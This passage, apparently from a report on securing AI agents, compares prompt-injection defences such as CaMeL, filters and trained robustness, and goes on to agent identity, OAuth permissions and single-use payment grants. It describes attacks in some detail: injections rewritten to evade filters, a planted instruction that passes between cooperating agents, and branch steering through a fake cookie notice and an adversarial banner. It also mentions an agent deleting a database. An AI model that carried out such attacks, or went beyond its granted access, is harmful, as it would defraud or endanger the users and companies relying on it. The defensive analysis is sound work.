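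Debenedetti and colleagues say CaMeL doesn't fully solve prompt injection, because users have to write and maintain the policies and may tire of approving exceptions. Willison calls it the first credible defence that doesn't just add more AI, but he is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. CaMeL also doesn't protect against a planner that misjudges a legitimate request. Neither the PocketOS deletion nor the false police tip involved injected text, so CaMeL's separation of planning from reading wouldn't have prevented either.

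### Fewer attacks and fewer finished tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent does jobs such as paying bills and encounters text planted to redirect it. They concluded that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. Later tests by other researchers confirm that CaMeL stops most attacks, but it also keeps the agent from finishing many of its tasks.

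*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding of these tests and compares ten defences on five models. It first uses AgentDojo's standard attack, whose wording never changes. Another model then rewrites the attack over six rounds, with only each version's success rate as feedback. A real attacker could get similar feedback by counting the payments that arrive.

The rewriting made filters much less effective. These are programs that look for injected instructions in what the agent reads. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, a filter called PIGuard stopped every standard attack but let 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeed. With another filter, DataFilter, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. It doesn't have to recognise an attack, so rewording the attack helps little as long as the policies are right. But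 on four of the five models, CaMeL caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed of any defence.

Two less restrictive systems left the agent more useful. Progent, which limits tool calls to those that fit the user's request, and ROPE, which tracks where values come from, each lowered the agent's task completion rate by at most 7 percentage points. Some of AutoDojo's researchers also developed ROPE, so they have an interest in that comparison.

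*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a starker trade-off on a set of newly written attacks. Without a defence, 17.5% of the attacks succeeded. CaMeL cut this to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. The PromptArmor filter let 7.5% of attacks succeed, and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so the difference in security may be only one successful attack against three. The difference in completed tasks is much too large to attribute to the small sample. On these numbers, most businesses would choose the filter, although the AutoDojo results give reason to doubt that it would be as effective against an attacker who kept rewriting the attack.

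CaMeL also costs more to run because it uses more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the median task needed about 2.8 times as many tokens with CaMeL as with no defence, the most of any defence in the comparison.

CaMeL's design rules out some of the lost tasks. Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much the user leaves open. "Pay the bill in this file" fixes the action but leaves the amount and recipient to the file, and CaMeL can plan for that. "Do everything on my to-do list" leaves the actions themselves to a document, which CaMeL's planner isn't allowed to read. These open-ended requests are some of the most convenient to give an agent, but also the most dangerous. On undefended GPT-4o-mini, the standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of them, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more specific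 kinds of request.

The guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each runs CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of all job applicants. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator included the summary, which still contained that instruction, in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, including the text that the other two agents had handled as untrusted, and added the email to its plan.

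Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, so the receiving planner gets only the instructions. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL hardly changes the measured rate compared with CaMeL on each agent, but an attacker who knows about the gap it closes could target that gap every time. Agents also completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was smaller with stronger models.

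### Planning clicks without seeing the screen

CaMeL's planner can write `pay(account, amount)` without looking at anything, because the payment tool always takes the same two fields. On a screen, the next click depends on what is displayed. The payment page might open with a cookie notice, or the login might have expired. An ordinary computer-use agent takes a new screenshot after each action to decide on the next one, so hidden text can influence every decision.

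In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes down in advance what to do in every situation it expects. Each part of the plan observes, verifies and then acts. For the invoice, the program might have a perception model describe the screen, then check whether the description matches "a payment form is open". If it does, the program requests the position of the account field and clicks there. If not, it follows another branch, perhaps one that looks for a menu. The interpreter uses these results, but the planner never sees them.

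Such plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, and about half of their steps were alternatives that didn't run. By comparison, CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo averaged 52 lines and about four branches.

The researchers tested the system on OSWorld, a collection of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs and websites. Their headline result is that the protected agent retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That percentage is based on the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved without protection in one attempt each. The protected version, with Claude as the perception model, solved 62 of those tasks when it had five attempts at each and only one had to succeed. On the first attempt, it solved 31, or 28%. The first-attempt figure is more relevant to tasks like paying an invoice, because a company can't make five payments and keep only the best one.

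The researchers also limited the unprotected Claude to 15 steps per task, and it scored 37.7%. Its published score with 50 steps was 58.1%, so the loss is probably larger when compared with a Claude agent allowed 50 steps.

The reported gain of up to 19% for small open models compares three attempts with protection to one without. With one attempt each, the small model UI-TARS solved 51 of the 339 automatically checked tasks with protection and 60 without. That is a modest loss, especially for a system that can't look at the screen while planning, but the protected version also had a much larger model as its planner.

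Protection increased the number of tokens by 88%. A variant that called the planner again at each step needed about 30 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, with similar success.

Text on the screen can't add an action to the plan, but the protection against false values is mostly gone. A policy can check a payment to account 9026 but not the effect of `click(450, 120)`, so Foerster and colleagues ran their system without policies. An attacker can then deceive the perception model so that the program follows a harmful path already in the plan, an attack the researchers call *branch steering*.

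In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. Nearly every plan for browsing the web includes a step that looks for cookie notices and clicks on them, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. The researchers tried two extra checks. One compared the click with the page's underlying structure, and the other asked a second model to look at the screenshot. The checks flagged the attack in six of ten runs with a standard advertisement and five of ten with a more flexible format. Each check also raised a false alarm on three of eight harmless browser tasks.

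Neither check caught another attack, which used a banner that looked like random noise. The researchers had calculated the banner's pixels from the public internals of UI-TARS. The banner made the model click a link to a particular drug instead of the natural products database the user wanted, and give a plausible reason for doing so.

Foerster and colleagues argue that stealing money this way would be harder than diverting a click, because the user's own task would have to include a payment and the attacker would have to falsify at least two answers consistently, such as the positions of the recipient field and the confirm button. The bookkeeper's task already includes a payment. The attacker may also need only one false answer, because the plan reads the account number from the invoice and types whatever it gets.

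Policies could also work on screens if a program translated each click into its meaning, which browser software can sometimes do. Foerster and colleagues leave this to future work.

Both extensions of CaMeL come partly from people with a stake in the approach. Ilia Shumailov, who helped develop CaMeL, coauthored both papers and works at AI Sequrity Company, as do two of his coauthors on the screen paper. They nevertheless published attacks that defeat their own system.

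### Training the model to ignore the hidden line

A model that reads the invoice and ignores the hidden line needs neither a separate planner nor a policy, and it can still work through a to-do list. Not long ago, this defense looked weak. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Some competing models reached 92%.

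The rates have fallen quickly since. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, gives the success rate of a single attack on computer use as 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.43% for the later Claude Mythos Preview. For Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. TechFeed describes a newer and broader test, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios across coding, tool use and screen use. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with a single attempt and 2.0% with 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of those models' system card, reports that robustness has improved again.

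Filters around the model can help further. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser against an adaptive attacker with up to 100 attempts. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards.

These impressive results suggest that training can help more than a little. For most office work, an attack rate of 0.2% with no loss of completed tasks is better than a system that finishes half as much. The rate is also no higher than Peters-Gill and colleagues measured with CaMeL on each agent, but the two tests used different attacks, so their results can't be used to rank the defences.

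These results call for caution for three reasons. First, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, even if the scenarios represent real attacks well. Second, repeated attempts still help the attacker. If the test rate of 0.2% per attempt carried over to real mailboxes, a thief who sent the false invoice to 10,000 companies could expect about 20 payments. Third, Willison's objection to filters, that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", applies to trained models too, because attackers choose the cases that work.

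The third and most serious reason is that a low rate may be due more to weak attacks in the test than to a strong model. Ma and colleagues found that the standard AgentDojo attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so every defence they added to that model looked nearly perfect at first. They also cite Nasr and colleagues, whose attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences. Those attackers knew exactly how each defence worked, had large amounts of computing power and could inspect the model's internals. An attacker targeting a commercial model can't inspect its internals, so 90% is a worst case and not a forecast for Opus 5. But a collection of 1,130 existing attacks can't show how the model would fare against someone who spent a month attacking it. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection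 may never be fully solved.

The hidden line in the invoice is harder to guard against because it needn't look like an instruction. "Our new account ends in 9026" is the kind of fact an invoice normally contains, so a model trained to ignore commands in documents could follow its training and still pay the thief. Only a comparison with a source outside the document, such as the supplier register, can settle which number is right. A model might skip this check, so a policy should run it every time.

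CaMeL's restrictions are probably justified for a task like paying invoices, where the steps are predictable and a mistake is expensive. They are harder to justify for an agent that researches hotels or sorts a mailbox, as long as it can't send money or confidential files. An operator who uses CaMeL should still choose a well-trained model as the reader, because the policy may not cover every value the reader returns, and a summary that goes straight back to the user can be false without breaking any rule.

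### Rules that depend on earlier steps

An agent in a personnel department may need to read the salary file to answer managers' questions and to email outside recruiters. A list of permissions that allows both actions also allows the agent to email the salaries to a recruiter. CaMeL can catch this by tracking the salary figures into the email. In an ordinary agent, one model does all the reading and writing, so nobody can tell which parts of the email came from the file, but a checker can still record that the agent opened it.

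Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a general definition of such rules. Each policy, numbered *j*, is a function:

π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent, with registered details such as its purpose and owner. (Fatmi used A for the action.) P_i is the path so far, a list of the first *i* steps with the type, input and output of each. The proposed next step, s*, has a type and an input but no output yet. Σ is information shared across all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy. As in Fatmi's design, the same inputs must always give the same result.

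An ordinary permission is the special case that looks only at the agent and the type of action. An instruction in a prompt isn't a policy in this sense at all, because it can't stop a step. Kaptein and colleagues give examples that use progressively more information:

| Rule | What it looks at | When it objects |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | The agent | The agent would run outside its permitted hours |
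| Approval first | The agent, its earlier steps and the proposed step | A high-risk agent wants to act outside the company and no earlier step is a human approval |
| Data leaks | The sensitivity of data already read, and the proposed step | The agent wants to send something outside after reading sensitive data |
| Information barrier | All of these, plus the shared information | The agent has seen one side of a deal and its next step involves the other |

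The policy on data leaks gives a score instead of a yes or no. Suppose a company rates its data from 0 for public to 4 for most secret, and the salary file is a 3. Before the agent opens the file, an email to a recruiter scores 0. Afterwards, the same email scores 3/4, or 0.75. The system combines the scores of all the policies as v = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j), where π_j is the score from policy j. If a second policy gives the email 0.2, the combined score is 1 − (0.25 × 0.8) = 0.8. The company sets thresholds at which the system lets a step pass, pauses to ask a person, or blocks it.

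The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the policies are independent, and two rules about confidential data rarely would be. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many small scores can add up to block an action that no single policy would block. They acknowledge that nobody yet has the data to turn the scores into real probabilities. All three are affiliated with the company Kyvvu, and in the Kyvvu product they describe, the scores only indicate how serious a concern is. They ran no experiments, so the case for their design rests on the argument that some violations can't be seen in any single step. That argument is sound, and yes-or-no rules are enough to act on it.

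A rule about the path is less precise than data-flow tracking. Once the agent has opened the salary file, an email telling the recruiter that a meeting has moved to three o'clock also scores 0.75. CaMeL would allow that email if its text came only from the user. For an ordinary agent, the score is reasonable because anything the model has read might influence what it writes. A company could reduce false alarms by assigning salary questions and recruiters' emails to separate agents, as long as those agents can't share the data.

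A rule can also require a step without checking its result. One proposed policy against prompt injection requires a check for personal data before the agent uses such data, but as written, the policy is satisfied if that check appears anywhere in the path, whatever it finds. Scripts are a separate problem because a single recorded step may both read a file and send it elsewhere, leaving no second step for the rule to check.

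The personnel agent might open the salary file in a desktop program and send the email from a terminal, so a checker that watches only one of these interfaces would miss the leak. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that translates each action into a standard description of its effect, whichever interface the agent uses. When the agent reads a confidential file, the system attaches a label to the content it returns. If the agent later tries to send labelled content to an outsider, the system treats the attempt as a disclosure, which needs its own permission.

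Zhu and Wang tested a reference version with 12 kinds of effect, five interfaces and 60 routes from a request to its effect. An independent checker found no violations in 3,464 recorded runs. The researchers built the test scenarios, so the results show that the software follows its own rules, not that it would catch leaks in a working office. The guarantee covers only listed routes. If the agent captures the salary table with an unlisted screenshot tool, the image has no label, and the system would treat an email with the image attached like any other.

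## Giving an agent its own identity and limited permissions

A rule such as "agents may not refund more than $500" works only if the payment service can identify requests from agents. Often it can't, because the agent has logged in with a person's account. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is planning a project to show companies how to give agents their own identities and permissions.

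### An agent with an employee's password

Suppose Dana manages customer support at a retailer and gives an agent her username and password so it can handle refunds. The payment service then receives Dana's requests and the agent's under the same name. If a batch of odd refunds goes out overnight, the log lists them under Dana's name, and she can't easily prove that she didn't issue them.

Her login also gives the agent far more access than it needs. Dana can look up customers' addresses, issue store credit and change other employees' accounts, so the agent can too. An overly broad credential also let the PocketOS agent delete a database. If Dana's agent goes wrong, the quickest way to stop it is to lock her account, which also locks out the person best able to fix the refunds.

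NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two members of the project, describes this kind of credential sharing as already common. An agent running under Dana's account on her laptop causes the same confusion without anyone sharing a password, because the laptop treats every command as hers. Long-lived API keys have the same problem, and people leave them in configuration files, notes and logs.

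The post recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates it. A commenter from the software company Atsign said the log should then show that "Alice's agent acted on Alice's authority", not that Alice did it herself.

### What NIST has asked and published

The project began in February 2026 with a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The NCCoE builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to how it built them. In the paper, it proposes doing this for agents and asks companies what they would find useful.

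Some of the questions Booth and colleagues ask apply to any software, such as how to issue and revoke keys. Others are harder because of how agents work. They ask how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict in advance. An administrator can list the permissions a payroll program needs because a programmer wrote down every step it takes. They also ask what should happen when an agent combines several sources into one answer. An employee might have permission to see a team's rota and a list of its medical appointments with the names removed, but an agent that combined the two could reveal which colleague is ill, which the employee isn't allowed to know.

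They name six existing standards that the project might use:

| Standard | What it could do for a refund agent |
|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Let the agent find and call the refund tool |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Provide tokens that permit some requests and not others |
| OpenID Connect | Confirm which person has logged in |
| SPIFFE, with its software SPIRE | Give the running agent a cryptographic identity |
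| SCIM | Create, update and remove the agent's accounts across systems |
| Next Generation Access Control | Decide on access from attributes of the user, the data and the policy |

The project would cover only agents inside an organisation, such as office assistants, security tools and agents that write and deploy software. Agents arriving from untrusted outside sources would have to wait for a later stage. This is a sensible place to start, because a retailer can register its own agents but not everybody else's. It leaves out a problem that many businesses already have, though. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, the Better Identity Coalition told NIST that online commerce needs a reliable way to distinguish people, authorized agents and malicious bots. (Whether a website must accept a customer's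 agent at all is a separate legal dispute.)

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk scheduled for November. SpruceID (2026), which sells identity software, proposed attaching an agent's identity and permissions to the enclosed environment it runs in. An agent that needs more permissions would ask a person or another authorized agent, and SpruceID wants each request to be clear to someone who hasn't followed the task. In response to a separate NIST enquiry about agent security, an OpenID Foundation group (2026) warned that people expect fine-grained control from identity systems that are still maturing.

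In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens. They cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), and apply to tokens in general. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a second post on agents, followed in October. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence" and means AI), now has a summary of the comments, and more can be submitted on a rolling basis. The center has not yet written a project description, so companies deploying agents today have advice from NIST but no example system to copy.

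### How an agent gets limited access

MCP uses OAuth as its main way of authorizing agents, and Booth and colleagues note that it follows the draft of OAuth 2.1. OAuth lets a program act for a person without having the person's password. If Dana connects the support agent to the payment service this way, the process looks roughly like this:

1. The agent's software sends Dana's browser to an authorization server, a program that issues tokens. It asks for one scope, which the company might call `refunds:create`.
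2. Dana logs in there, so the agent never sees her password. A consent screen shows which software wants access and what it wants to do, and she agrees.
3. The authorization server returns a one-time code, which the agent's software exchanges for an access token.
4. The software attaches the token to each refund request. The payment service checks that the token is genuine and hasn't expired, that its scope covers refunds, and that its *audience*, the service it is meant for, is the payment service.

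The token can identify both Dana and the agent's software, so the log can record that the software acted on her authority. But the log may not show which copy of the software acted. If the retailer runs fifty copies under one registration, it needs something like SPIFFE to tell them apart.

Checking the audience protects Dana if someone misuses a token issued for another tool. Suppose she also connects the agent to a calendar service, and a dishonest employee there copies the token the service receives. The payment service will reject that token because the token's audience is the calendar service.

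An ordinary token works for anyone who has it, so expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. NIST also recommends methods such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which the sender has to prove that it holds a secret key as well as the token. The agent can keep its access after a token expires if the software holds a second token that it can exchange for new access tokens without asking Dana again.

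If the agent later needs to email a customer, the mail service refuses the request because the agent's token doesn't cover it. The agent's software then sends Dana back to the consent screen to approve another scope. This is better than requesting every permission on the first day, but it can produce many consent screens and, as NIST warns, approval fatigue. MCP also has a feature called elicitation for asking the user for more information during a task. If someone uses it to ask for Dana's password and she types it in, the agent can impersonate her again, so the MCP specification warns against requesting sensitive information this way.

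The retailer can stop the agent by revoking its access, without affecting Dana's login. The revocation may not take effect immediately, because many tokens carry a digital signature that the payment service can check without contacting the authorization server. A token checked this way keeps working until it expires, even if it has been revoked. With a ten-minute token, an agent that issues a refund every fifteen seconds could issue up to 40 more after its access is revoked.

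When an agent runs at night, Dana isn't there to consent to its actions. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a design called AgentBound that splits the permission in two. Dana signs a *standing delegation*, which sets the agent's maximum scope, its schedule and an end date but can't authorize any action directly. Each night, the system fetches the latest version of the company's rules, then uses the delegation to create a short-lived token for that night's work. If Dana tightens a rule on Tuesday afternoon, the agent follows the new rule that night.

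### When one program acts for another

A *confused deputy* is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In the standard example, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had no way to keep its own write permission from applying to the file the user chose.

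Agents can easily make the same mistake. For example, a temporary warehouse worker who has no authority to issue refunds might ask the support agent to send $450 to his own card. The agent has a valid token, so the payment service treats the request as permitted and pays. Prompt injection works similarly, except that the person without authority is whoever wrote the text the agent reads.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes limiting an agent to the permissions shared by everyone in the chain that gave it the job. Suppose Dana assigns some refunds to a planning agent, which passes the payments to another agent:

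- Dana may refund up to $5,000 and view the payroll.
- The planning agent may refund up to $500 and email customers.
- The payments agent may refund up to $2,000 and charge cards.

Refunds are the only permission on all three lists, and the lowest limit is $500, so the payments agent may refund up to $500 for this job and do nothing else. If the planning agent's permission expires at five o'clock, the payments agent can't issue refunds for it after that. The warehouse worker's list doesn't include refunds, so a chain that starts with him can't lead to a refund.

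The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies, adopts the same rule, so an agent that coordinates others can't give them authority it lacks. It is hard to get information about the whole chain of callers to the service that makes the decision. According to Tallam, existing policy engines usually consider only the most recent caller, which here is the payments agent with its $2,000 limit. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still under development, as a way to pass this information from one agent to the next and reduce permissions at each step.

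Tallam argues that this removes the confused deputy problem by design. It does in the warehouse worker's case, but not for prompt injection. When Dana asks the agent to work through customers' emails and one contains a false instruction, the chain includes Dana and her agents but not the email's author. A $450 refund to the author is therefore within the permissions of everyone in the chain. The shared limit still prevents the agent from paying out $2,000 or charging a card, but to stop the $450 refund, a system has to track where the instruction came from, as CaMeL does.

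An agent may also work for several people at once. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South) lists this as a separate case. If Dana and the warehouse worker both give the agent instructions in the same group chat, the system has to decide whose permissions apply to each action. Using only the permissions they share would be safe, but then the agent couldn't issue refunds for Dana whenever the warehouse worker was in the chat.

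### Forty refunds of $450

Suppose the retailer has followed all this advice. The agent has its own identity, a short-lived token that works only at the payment service, and permission to issue refunds of up to $500 each. One night, it issues 40 refunds of $450, for a total of $18,000. Each request is in scope and passes every check.

More detailed permissions don't solve this. A scope such as `refunds:create` is only a label, so the payment service needs a separate rule for the $500 limit. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that NIST recommends for finer control, can include the amount and currency in the permission. But limiting the size of each refund doesn't limit how many refunds the agent issues.

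Kaul and colleagues draw a broader conclusion. Like Fatmi, they argue that knowing who an agent is and what it may access doesn't settle whether a particular action should go ahead. They also use refunds as an example. A refund within the agent's limit might still need a manager's approval or the customer's consent, or fall in a period when the company has suspended refunds. They define a successful attack as one in which both of these conditions hold:

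R_S(α) = Valid and α ∉ I_O

Here α is the action, R_S is the access check at the site that receives it, and I_O is the set of actions the owner intends. The forty refunds meet the first condition, and they meet the second if Dana wouldn't have wanted them. The second condition is harder to check because a company can write down its access rules but never everything it intends.

AgentBound therefore checks each action against three things before it runs: the agent's token, a set of rules that the owner has written and signed, which Kaul and colleagues call a constitution, and the receiving site's description of what the action does, including whether anyone can reverse it. Each check can permit the action, deny it or require a review, and the strictest result applies. For example, if an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign that its token permits but the constitution says needs a review,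 the campaign waits until a person approves it. The reviewer can't approve anything the token forbids.

This is a strong argument against relying on scopes, but a weaker one against policy engines, which can check more than access rights. Fatmi's design, for example, checks how much the agent has already paid out that day. With a daily limit of $2,000, the agent could issue four refunds of $450, for a total of $1,800. A fifth would bring the total to $2,250, so the engine would hold it for Dana. It is also easy to write a rule for a suspension of refunds or a manager's approval. The payment service doesn't have to track the total itself, because the AuthZEN specification gives services a standard way to request a decision from an outside policy engine.

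Tallam objects that existing policy engines are designed to judge each request separately, and that feeding them a session's history causes errors and slows them down. Errors are a real risk if the agent sends all 40 requests at once, because the engine may check the day's total before adding any of them, find $0 paid out each time, and approve them all. To prevent this, the system has to reserve each amount before approving the refund, and release it if the payment fails. The total also has to cover the right group of agents, since ten agents with separate $2,000 limits can pay out $20,000 between them.

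But these are ordinary engineering problems, and Tallam's solution can add a layer that tracks the session around an existing policy engine. Each decision took less than ten microseconds in the reference implementation, although Tallam has not yet tested the whole system with live agents.

Even a correct total doesn't show whether the refunds were right. If the retailer has just recalled a $450 pushchair, Dana may want all 40 refunds issued that night, but the limit will keep 36 customers waiting. The engine could account for the recall only if somebody had entered it and written a rule for it. A commenter under NIST's post made the general objection: "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission."

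AgentBound has the same weakness. It would stop the forty refunds only if the constitution contained a daily limit and something supplied the running total. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that their protection depends on the quality of the written rules. They also suggest requiring a review when the model's confidence is low, but that relies on a figure that, by their own account, an attacker might manipulate. They have not yet reported test results. Their design mainly adds to a good policy engine a clear division of who writes which rules, so that a site's warning about an irreversible action counts even if the agent's owner never thought of it.

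### Approving the agent before it starts

Somebody at the retailer has to decide whether an agent should handle refunds at all, and choose the $500 and $2,000 limits. The World Economic Forum, which wrote its playbook with the consulting firm Capgemini, proposes recording these decisions in a document called an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Each profile authorizes an agent for one purpose, so a company that uses the same agent for refunds and for ordering stock needs two profiles. Agents that work together on one job share a profile.

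The company should first ask whether it needs an agent. If someone can script every step in advance, such as refunding any parcel that arrives more than ten days late, ordinary automation is more predictable and easier to maintain. If it does need one, it fills in seven sections. For Dana's agent, they might look like this:

| Section | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Handles refund requests, never store credit; Dana is the owner |
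| B. Operating context | US customers; order system and payment service |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Refunds up to $500; anything beyond $2,000 a day goes to Dana |
| D. Controls and enforcement | Ten-minute tokens; payment service applies both limits |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | At least 99% correct on 500 past cases before any limit rises |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Daily totals, complaints and every change of model |
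| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization | Finance and security approve; review every six months |

The company completes the profile in three phases: designing the system, preparing and deploying it, and monitoring it in use. It can't move to the next phase until the relevant sections meet set criteria and the responsible people have approved them. The profile should list every MCP connection, with its scope and the conditions for revoking it. Agents that employees build for themselves also need a profile once they connect to company systems, spread across teams or take actions with serious consequences.

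In this process, the retailer considers whether it has good reason to trust this agent with this job, which a token cannot establish, and names the person accountable for the agent's results. The World Economic Forum notes that many of a company's agents may run on the same model, so one flaw could affect all of them at once. Approving each use separately at least forces the company to consider what that flaw could do in both refunds and stock ordering.

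The approval still rests on a prediction that the agent will behave as it did in the tests. The five hundred past cases may not include a night like the one with the forty refunds, and a new version of the model may behave differently. The playbook therefore requires fresh approval after material changes. To limit approval fatigue, it advises companies to reserve checkpoints for actions with serious consequences.

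A profile doesn't enforce anything by itself. If section C sets a daily limit of $2,000 and nobody configures the payment service to apply it, the agent can still pay out $18,000. The World Economic Forum wants profiles to become machine-readable files that software can enforce while the agent runs, so that the limit Dana signs is also the one the payment service uses.

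## Approving one exact action before it takes effect

A permission to issue refunds of up to $500 covers thousands of possible refunds. For a large payment, a company may prefer to approve one transfer, with every detail fixed, and be sure the agent can't send a different one. An ordinary approval doesn't ensure this, because time passes before the payment. In that time, the agent can change the account number, the balance can fall, or an administrator can tighten a rule.

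*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes EBL-Core, a set of rules for this interval. Under these rules, a system approves the final payment instruction instead of the request or plan behind it. It then issues an *execution grant*, a permission that works once and only for that instruction. The researchers work at Havenlon, a security company, so they have a commercial interest in such controls. But they say that existing policy languages, credentials and monitors can supply most of the parts, and they present EBL-Core as a specification of how the parts must fit together.

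### One transfer from request to payment

The paper's worked example sends 7,500 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. A bank transfer with the same amounts and rules would go through these steps:

1. A company's treasurer asks an agent to pay the supplier Brandt Paper. A trusted program records the *intent* in a structured form: pay up to €10,000 from the main account to the account ending in 4417, within about 17 minutes.
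2. The agent produces the final payload: €7,500 to account 4417, with a fee of at most €25. It can't leave anything open, such as a choice between two accounts.
3. The system compares the payload with two layers of policy. The *root policy* contains rules that everyday administrators can't override, including a limit of €10,000. The *operational policy* contains the everyday rules, which lower the limit to €9,000.
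4. Each policy also requires evidence. The root policy asks for proof that the recipient is on the approved list and that the account holds enough money. The operational policy asks for approval from a set number of people. The evidence has to be current and refer to this transfer.
5. The system decides to allow the transfer.
6. It writes a *release contract*, which records the decision together with fingerprints of the intent, payload, policies and evidence. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from data, and in practice any change to the data gives a different code. The contract can't move money.
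7. A program called the grant issuer verifies the contract and issues a grant for this transfer.
8. The payment program checks the grant, the contract and the current conditions. If everything still holds, it sends the money and marks the grant as used.

The two policy layers protect the company from careless changes to its everyday rules. If Allow(K, P) is the set of actions that pass under root policy K and operational policy P, then

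Allow(K, P) ⊆ Allow(K, ∅)

where ∅ is an empty operational policy. Adding an operational policy can only remove actions from the permitted set. A manager who edits the everyday rules could lower the limit to €5,000 but couldn't raise it to €50,000 or drop the approved list. This holds for one version of the root policy. Somebody with enough authority can still replace the root policy itself, and it may have been wrong to begin with.

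### The decision function

Wu and colleagues write the decision in step 5 as a function:

Γ_K(P, I, x, Ev, Ctx, t) → (d, r, π)

Γ is the decision procedure, and the other symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning | For this transfer |
|---|---|---|
| K | Root policy | Limit of €10,000 |
| P | Operational policy | Limit of €9,000 |
| I | Intent | Pay Brandt Paper up to €10,000 |
| x | The final payload | €7,500 to account 4417 |
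| Ev | Evidence | List entry, balance, approvals |
| Ctx | Context, meaning other facts the decision uses | Account enabled, balance of €10,000 |
| t | Time of the decision | 100 seconds into the permitted period |
| d | Decision | ALLOW |
| r | Reason | OK |
| π | Derivation, a record of the steps from inputs to decision | Lets another program check the result |

The function returns ALLOW only if the input is complete, the payload stays within the intent, both policies permit it, and the evidence for each policy is valid. If several conditions fail, the function reports the first in a fixed order. A transfer of €12,000 would break both policies, but the reported reason would be `INTENT_BINDING_FAILED`, because the treasurer asked for €10,000 at most and the intent comes before the policies in that order. A transfer of €9,500 would fit the intent and the root policy but fail with `OPERATIONAL_POLICY_DENY`.

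Evidence can be valid, unknown, missing, expired or in conflict, and only valid evidence counts. If two records conflict on whether Brandt Paper is on the approved list, the transfer doesn't go ahead until somebody resolves the conflict.

In Fatmi's design, a DEFER answer makes an action wait for a person. EBL-Core has no equivalent, so it returns DENY when an approval is missing. When the approval arrives, the system makes a new decision with the new evidence and leaves the old one unchanged. The decision function can't read a clock, access a website or call a language model while it runs. Everything it uses has to be among its inputs, so an auditor can rerun a decision, as in Fatmi's design.

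### A different account after approval

Suppose hidden text in the supplier's invoice leads the agent to replace account 4417 with 9026 after it has received the grant. The payment program computes the fingerprint of the new instruction, finds that it doesn't match the contract, and refuses to pay. The refusal doesn't use up the grant, so the original transfer can still go through. The agent could ask for a new decision on the transfer to 9026, but that would fail too, because the treasurer's intent names 4417.

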